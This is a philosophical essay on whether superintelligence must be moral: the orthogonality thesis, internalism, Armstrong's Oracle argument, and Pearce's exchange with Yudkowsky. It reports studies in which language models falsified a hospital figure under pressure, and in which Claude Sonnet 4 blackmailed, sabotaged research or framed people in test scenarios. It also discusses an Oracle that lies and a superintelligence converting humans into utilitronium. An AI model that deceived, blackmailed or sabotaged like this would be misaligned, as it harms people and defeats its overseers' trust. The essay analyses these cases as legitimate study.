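Dung argues that a ruthless machine would be possible even if a strong form of internalism were true. Weaker forms clearly allow for one. On conditional internalism, moral judgments are sure to motivate only agents who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, so an abnormal machine might judge killing wrong and feel no reluctance to kill. If the motivation is defeasible, a machine might be reluctant to kill people and do it anyway.

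Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version, on which every sincere moral judgement brings some motivation. He then considers an amoralist who is a professor of moral philosophy and gives excellent ethical advice. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's moral judgements are sincere. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly "what people call wrong", or perhaps lacks some concept. Neither explanation involves a lack of intelligence.

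The same goes for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. On Dung's reading, strong internalism only settles how to describe this machine, as one that doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong. It doesn't rule out building one, which Dung calls "not comforting."

This exposes a problem in the realist argument. The more sincere moral judgement requires, the easier it is to believe that everyone who makes such judgements has some motive to act on them, but the harder it is to be sure that a superintelligence would make them. If knowing that killing is wrong requires some motivation not to kill, being able to pass any ethics exam would not be enough to show that a machine knows it.

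An internalist could reply that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgement is worse than humans at ethics and so isn't a superintelligence. But this makes it true by definition that a superintelligence has moral motives, and doesn't show that a machine better than us at everything else would have them.

A better reply is that Dung treats internalism too much as a rule about words. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as the view that judgement and motivation have a necessary link, "conceptual or metaphysical". If the link is metaphysical, grasping that an act is wrong might be a state that by its nature motivates whoever is in it. The internalist could then argue that a superintelligence would have to enter this state to understand people well enough to outwit them. This argument would threaten the orthogonality thesis, but it needs evidence that predicting people requires sharing their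 moral judgements. Dung mentions that Peter Railton appeals to cognitive deficits in psychopaths to connect moral thinking with intelligence. Psychopaths who are good at manipulating people would be evidence against the internalist's argument.

Even then, a superintelligence might not act on its moral motive. Sekatskaya argues that recognising an obligation does not make an agent unable to violate it, since we can blame agents only if they are free to do wrong. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, suggests that conflicts between the goals a superintelligence adopts could instead leave it unable to act at all.

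### Armstrong's designers and oracles

Armstrong sets aside the debate about moral realism because he considers it too contentious and impossible to settle by experiment at present. He asks instead which motivations people could build into an AI. He argues mainly against Convergence, the thesis that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals.

Suppose a designer has some goal G, perhaps an immoral one, and can build a superintelligence. If Convergence is true, then for nearly every G, the designer can't build a superintelligence that has G as its goal. The designer would fail even after learning about Convergence and trying every trick to avoid it, such as programming the AI not to care about morality. An AI that improves itself in stages would also fail to keep its goal, however hard it tried. Armstrong thinks this is very unlikely. He adds that if designers tend to fail to give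 their machines the goals they intend, we might expect the machines to have a wider range of goals, and that it is odd to assume the designers would all err in the same direction.

Armstrong's argument relies on his earlier claim that a superintelligence with goal G can exist. He supports this claim with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI can't run on any real computer, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent with impossible resources designing a practical machine to serve its goal. Müller and Cannon note that agents like AIXI can't revise their reward functions. A realist thinks that a truly general intelligence could and would revise its own, so here Armstrong does assume something that the realist denies.

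The argument about designers has some force even without that assumption. A realist can say that we should expect the designers to fail, just as flat-earthers would presumably fail to build a superintelligence that believed the Earth was flat. But we know why the flat-earthers would fail. The belief would cause errors in the machine's navigation and much else, so the machine would have to give it up to succeed. The realist needs a similar explanation of how an immoral goal would hinder a superintelligence.

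Armstrong's other argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If the Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask about the results of its options and pick the one that best serves G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. The AI would never need to ask what is right. A cruel human could also do the AI's job, and realists can't deny that cruel humans exist.

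Realists can deny that the Oracle would cooperate. If it knew what was right and this knowledge moved it strongly enough, it might refuse to answer or might lie. Realists may therefore say that an Oracle that answers everyone accurately is also impossible. But then they must say that nobody could build a machine with superhuman powers of prediction without giving it something like a conscience. That is much harder to believe than the claim that a superintelligent agent would question its own goals.

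### Evidence from existing AI systems

Dung thinks current AI research offers some support for the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare, and the system learns to score as highly on it as it can. If we identify a system's goals by patterns in its behaviour, as Dung does, then the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal, and its skill is independent of that goal. But Dung doubts whether every reward could produce a superintelligence's full range of abilities. He also notes that it is harder to say what goals systems trained in other ways would have, and that some of them may have none.

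In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models, which begin by learning to predict human writing. Most authors write things that their readers will find morally acceptable, he argues, so a model that learns to continue their texts learns their values too. It will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", and if asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest using human flesh as raw material.

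He also argues that intelligence needs values to work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, and no computer could evaluate them all. Language models don't have to, because they have learned which continuations are plausible, and what they have learned includes human values.

This explains why a machine needs a sense of relevance, but not why that sense has to be moral. Programs that play Go also face too many possibilities to check, and they have learned to concentrate on promising moves without learning any ethics. Heylighen could answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have to cope with everything. Even so, his argument would show only that such a machine needs many rules of thumb about what is worth considering. His view also doesn't help the moral realist much, because the models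 he describes get their values from human authors rather than by discovering moral truths.

A model that has absorbed human values might still not act on them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios in which pressure makes it tempting to do wrong. In one of them, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and several jobs, including hers, depend on a bonus for getting it below 30. The model first read about Dana and said which option was right. In a separate conversation, it had to choose as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should record the true figure, but in 20 of 32 attempts as Dana it entered 29 minutes.

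In about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening, this model usually took the action it had judged wrong. This happened more often than in matched versions without the pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap. Tulu 3, which another developer made by training the same underlying Llama model differently, showed no gap that the test could detect. The difference must come from the later training, because both models had learned from the same text beforehand.

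The models could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter, so part of the gap may come from acting without reasoning first. When Reblitz-Richardson let the two models with a gap think about the stakes before acting, their actions moved closer to their judgements. A realist could take this as a sign that the gap would disappear in a mind that thinks enough. However, in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone absent, thinking moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

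These models are far from superintelligent, and an internalist can deny that they sincerely judge anything, so the results can't refute the realist. But the results count against the idea that a machine that learns to make good moral judgements from human writing will learn to act on them in the process.

Developers can train a model to act on ethical reasons more often. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which an AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked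 at least as well.

This suggests that moral reasoning and moral conduct are connected in such models, much as Railton would expect. But Sonnet 4 had written the advice itself when given the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines. It could already produce the reasoning and still needed the training to act that way reliably.

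## Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence: does understanding suffering entail caring about it?

A machine can give excellent moral advice without caring about anyone. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that such a machine is ignorant of something, namely what it is like to suffer. Pearce is a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He hopes that our descendants will become full-spectrum superintelligences, conscious minds that grasp the felt experience of others as well as they grasp physics and mathematics. He thinks such minds would be benevolent, roughly because:

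1. Felt experience is part of the natural world.
2. A mind that cannot represent felt experience is ignorant of something real.
3. To represent agony fully is to feel it as bad.
4. A mind without egocentric bias would give everyone's agony the same weight.

Therefore a full-spectrum superintelligence would not wantonly hurt anyone.

Pearce argues that the motive to avoid cruelty comes from feeling the victim's pain, whereas internalists tie it to moral judgement. None of his premises is about moral judgement, so he doesn't need to settle whether an amoralist's judgements are sincere.

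The conclusion covers only wanton harm. Surgeons hurt their patients for good reasons, and a benevolent superintelligence might do the same. A paperclip maximiser also has a reason to hurt people, although a bad one. To rule out such a machine, Pearce must show that agony outweighs paperclips, not just that it matters.

### Mirror-touch synaesthesia and the six criteria

Pearce models a full-spectrum superintelligence on people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition. When they see you cut yourself, he writes, they are liable to feel a stab of pain as acutely as you do, and your pleasure gives them pleasure. He thinks this makes deliberate cruelty practically impossible. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a more general version of the same ability and understand your feelings better than you do. He grants that people with the condition could still do evil, because their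 ordinary human limits may keep them from working out what is best for everyone.

The example supports less than Pearce wants. If I feel pain whenever you are hurt, I have a reason to protect you, but also a reason to look away. A superintelligence that could edit itself might switch off its ability to feel others' pain. Pearce could reply that this would make it ignorant, but whether an agent prefers knowledge to comfort depends on what it already wants.

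Pearce also hopes that biotechnology will make unpleasant experience physically impossible. By his own standard, beings who couldn't suffer couldn't represent agony, so it is hard to see how they could be full-spectrum superintelligences. Perhaps they could restore the capacity briefly and remember what they learned, but then a mind can understand suffering without feeling it when it acts, and it needs some other motive to be kind.

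Pearce gives six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence, which he calls provisional:

- It combines the results of many separate processes into a single experienced world.
- It has a self, or something that does the same job.
- It can take the perspective of other minds.
- It can tell the important from the trivial.
- It can reason and solve problems in many states of consciousness, including some that no human has ever been in.
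- It has the mathematical, verbal and rule-following skills that IQ tests measure.

Pearce's argument relies mostly on perspective-taking and the ability to explore different states of consciousness. The requirements for a self and a single experienced world matter mainly because Pearce thinks computers can't meet them. The requirement to know what is important seems to bypass the argument about empathy, which isn't needed if a superintelligence must by definition know that suffering matters more than paperclips. Pearce also admits that what matters is "hugely contentious".

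### Which machines the argument covers

Pearce's argument gives no assurance about digital computers, because he thinks they are unconscious "zombies". He therefore accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for these machines. Programmers could tell an unconscious optimiser to turn all matter into "utilitronium", which would produce as much happiness as possible, or into "dolorium", which would produce suffering, and the optimiser wouldn't understand the difference.

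The binding problem makes Pearce doubt that computers can be conscious. Different parts of the brain process an object's colour, edges and motion, yet we experience a single object in a single scene. Pearce doesn't see how separate cells could produce this, even if each were slightly conscious. After all, 1.3 billion people in China don't form one mind, however much they communicate.

He therefore looks to quantum coherence, in which the parts of a system can form a whole that physicists can't describe part by part. He conjectures that perception is an extremely fast sequence of such states, and predicts that classical computers will never be conscious in any significant way. One objection is that a warm, noisy brain would destroy the coherence almost at once, within about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds by the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate. Pearce answers that the brain doesn't have to detect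 outside events that quickly, since on his account sensory signals only select which states occur.

He says this "is not a mainstream view" and that most AI researchers would find it idiosyncratic at best. He adds that there is no scientific consensus on what unifies consciousness. But his argument for benevolence doesn't depend on the quantum conjecture. If he is wrong about computers and some digital minds can suffer, the argument could apply to them too.

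Pearce also suggests worrying less about unconscious machines because they might be bad at outwitting people. Calculating human behaviour atom by atom would take longer than the age of the universe. A machine could use cruder methods to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, but Pearce doubts that a machine without feelings could understand why people talk about theirs. Language models count against this, because they have learned to predict much of what people write about their feelings, and on his view they feel nothing. In 2012 he conceded that his argument wasn't decisive and that it was probably safest to be agnostic about what unconscious machines could do.

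### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In 2013 Pearce argued about paperclip maximisers with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the online forum LessWrong, in the comments on a "Decision Theory FAQ". They disagreed about whether a mind could know what agony is like and still prefer another paperclip.

Yudkowsky described how such a machine would work. One part predicts the result of each possible action, and another picks the action that leads to the most paperclips. Neither part needs to feel pleasure or pain. He said that anyone who denies the machine is possible would have to deny that a superintelligence could work out how many paperclips each action leads to. If it can, someone can "hook up that calculation to a motor output". This resembles Armstrong's argument about the Oracle.

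A commenter called wedrifid argued that a paperclip maximiser would have no motive to study pain. Pearce, who posted as davidpearce, agreed, but answered that a machine ignorant of agony is ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world and so isn't superintelligent. A heroin addict may also have no motive to study anything except how to get heroin, he said, and we don't call the addict superintelligent. If the machine did find out what agony was like, Pearce couldn't see how its goal would survive the discovery. Anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture, he wrote, "simply hasn't understood it".

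In his next reply, Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximiser could model Pearce's brain in full. It would know how much Pearce wanted happiness and why he wrote about it as he did, and nothing he did would surprise it. If Pearce said that the machine still didn't "know" happiness because happiness didn't motivate it, then by the same standard he would never know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, because knowing would make him feel compelled to make paperclips too.

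Pearce said that if there really were a feeling of "clippiness", humans could add a module to their brains to experience it, just as they might add one to learn what echolocation is like for a bat. They would then know more than before. But he couldn't say how a mind that felt both agony and clippiness would choose between them, and wrote "I'm floundering here". His best guess was that nature contains only one scale of felt value, from pain to pleasure.

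His argument depends heavily on this guess. If there is only one such scale, a mind that feels anything as good or bad must feel it as pleasant or painful, and there is no feeling of "clippiness" to compete with agony. But Yudkowsky's machine doesn't need any feelings about paperclips. It only needs to rank its options by how many paperclips they lead to, and it could keep doing so after being given the capacity for pain. A commenter called CCC similarly argued that if a machine values both paperclips and pleasure, but values paperclips a million times more, pleasure will hardly affect what it does.

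Pearce seems right that predicting a pain is different from having it. Someone could know everything about a bat's ears and brain without knowing what echolocation feels like. But Bostrom's thesis concerns skill at achieving goals, and Yudkowsky's machine loses none of that skill by lacking the feeling. Even having the feeling might not make a machine care. Another commenter, Kawoomba, suggested that a machine that simulated suffering people in enough detail might contain parts that really suffered. Someone replied that this would change nothing unless those parts had some control over the machine's plans. Pearce thinks a digital simulation wouldn't suffer anyway, but the same problem could arise in a conscious machine if different parts produced its feelings and its choices.

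Yudkowsky also suggested that happiness feels compelling to us because the feeling is how our own motivation appears from the inside, so when we imagine another mind fully understanding happiness, we imagine it being moved as we are. Pearce objected that pleasure and motivation can occur separately, since heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire, and blocking certain opioid pathways while boosting dopamine can produce desire without pleasure. This may be a good objection to Yudkowsky's explanation, but it also raises a problem for Pearce. If bliss can occur without any desire for more, perhaps agony can occur without any desire to stop it. Pearce would say that being disturbing is part of what agony is, but he would still have to explain why being disturbed always leads to action when being blissful doesn't.

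Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree less about morality than one might expect. Yudkowsky thinks it is true that happiness is better than paperclips, but denies that this truth motivates every possible mind. He says he held a view like Pearce's in 1996 and definitely rejected it in 2003. Pearce said that someone could accept his rich notion of understanding without being a moral realist.

### Psychopaths, sadists and Jane's burger

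In the essay, Pearce considers the obvious objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer but don't care. He replies that representing another mind is a matter of degree. In his view, a sociopath represents the fact that the victim is in pain but not what the pain is like, and he suggests that by posthuman standards perhaps we are all "ignorant quasi-sociopaths".

When the commenter shminux pressed him on this, Pearce agreed that a psychopath can often predict other people's behaviour better than they can themselves. This is a significant concession, because if a person can be that good at manipulating others without sharing their feelings, then sharing them isn't necessary for the kind of intelligence that makes a superintelligence dangerous. Pearce could answer that psychopaths have feelings of their own to reason from, which an unconscious machine would lack. But then the machine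 would need only feelings of its own, and psychopaths have those without caring about others.

Pearce says that sadists misrepresent their victims' pain. When someone enjoys watching an animal squirm, he argues, the brain's own opioids colour how that person perceives it. Similarly, an electrode in the right part of the cortex can make anything seem funny, "even your child drowning before your eyes". But drowning isn't funny, and the animal doesn't enjoy its panic. Pearce may be right about some sadists, but enjoyment is a reaction to the pain and need not distort the sadist's understanding of it. A sadist might know exactly how terrible the animal feels and enjoy it for that reason.

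The step from "my pain is bad for me" to "everyone's pain counts" needs a separate argument. Pearce gives the example of Jane, who wants a burger, while a cow has a much stronger desire not to have its throat slit. He compares this with a night when Jane keeps drinking although she knows that tomorrow she will strongly wish she hadn't. In both cases, he says, she gives in to the weaker preference because it is more vivid to her, and an ideally rational agent would satisfy the stronger one. He argues that evolution has given each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the universe, and that Jane thinks the cow's desire matters less because she can't feel it.

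Jane can care more about lunch than about the cow without making the mistake of thinking that her desires are more important than the cow's from every point of view. She can accept that she isn't at the centre of anything and that the cow's terror is as real as her own would be. Her preference may be callous, but Pearce hasn't shown that it rests on a false belief.

The hangover is also different because it will be Jane's own. Pearce tries to answer this by appealing to Parfit's doubts about personal identity, much as Petersen blurs the distinction between an agent and its successors. But if Jane came to believe that tomorrow's Jane was in some sense another person, she might care less about the hangover rather than more about the cow.

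A paperclip maximiser doesn't have the bias towards itself that Pearce wants to remove, since it would melt itself down if that led to more paperclips. It can treat everyone's agony impartially by giving all of it, including its own, zero weight. Pearce's case against such a machine therefore rests on the premise that a mind which fully represents agony must care about it, and he hasn't shown this for minds built differently from ours.

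### Would a benevolent superintelligence want us?

Even if Pearce is right that every full-spectrum superintelligence would care about everyone's suffering, humans might not survive. Pearce doubts that a benevolent mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to carry on as we are. People kill animals in enormous numbers, and a mind that felt what the animals feel would have good reason to stop the killing. Pearce takes seriously the idea that posthuman minds would practise something like a high-tech version of Jainism, the Indian religion that teaches non-violence towards all living things.

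In the LessWrong comments, Pearce says he can't rule out that a full-spectrum superintelligence would convert humans into utilitronium, which seems to him the inescapable result of applying classical utilitarianism on a cosmic scale. He adds that if he expected an AI project to lead to superintelligence and didn't especially want to be converted, he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe existential risk.

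Nothing in Pearce's argument clearly prevents a superintelligence from killing people to turn their bodies into something happier, because a quick, painless death involves no agony. Whether it would do so depends on its goal, which Pearce describes in two ways. In the essay, it would maximise the well-being of all sentient beings. If the atoms in a person's body could produce far more happiness in some other form, this goal favours the conversion. In the example of Jane, an ideal agent satisfies the stronger preference, and most people have a very strong preference not to be turned into something else. This second kind of superintelligence would be safer for us, at least until it met or created beings with stronger preferences than ours.

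Pearce's own hopes are milder. He wants to raise people's normal level of happiness while leaving most of their values as they are. Yudkowsky didn't want even that to be a duty. He told Pearce that once he stopped believing the universe required him to be as happy as possible, he realised he didn't really want to be super happy all the time.

Häggström reports a compromise that Bostrom proposes in case morality requires us to maximise pleasure. Bostrom would set aside the Milky Way for humanity and turn the rest of the accessible universe into "hedonium", his word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Since the rest contains about a hundred billion galaxies, sparing ours would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this arrangement, and accepts that preferring it means not always putting morality first.

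A superintelligence that always put morality first would reject the arrangement if morality required maximising pleasure. The Milky Way is a tiny part of the accessible universe, but filled with hedonium it would contain far more pleasure than any human civilisation living there. People could keep their galaxy only if the superintelligence cared about what they wanted even when morality required something else.
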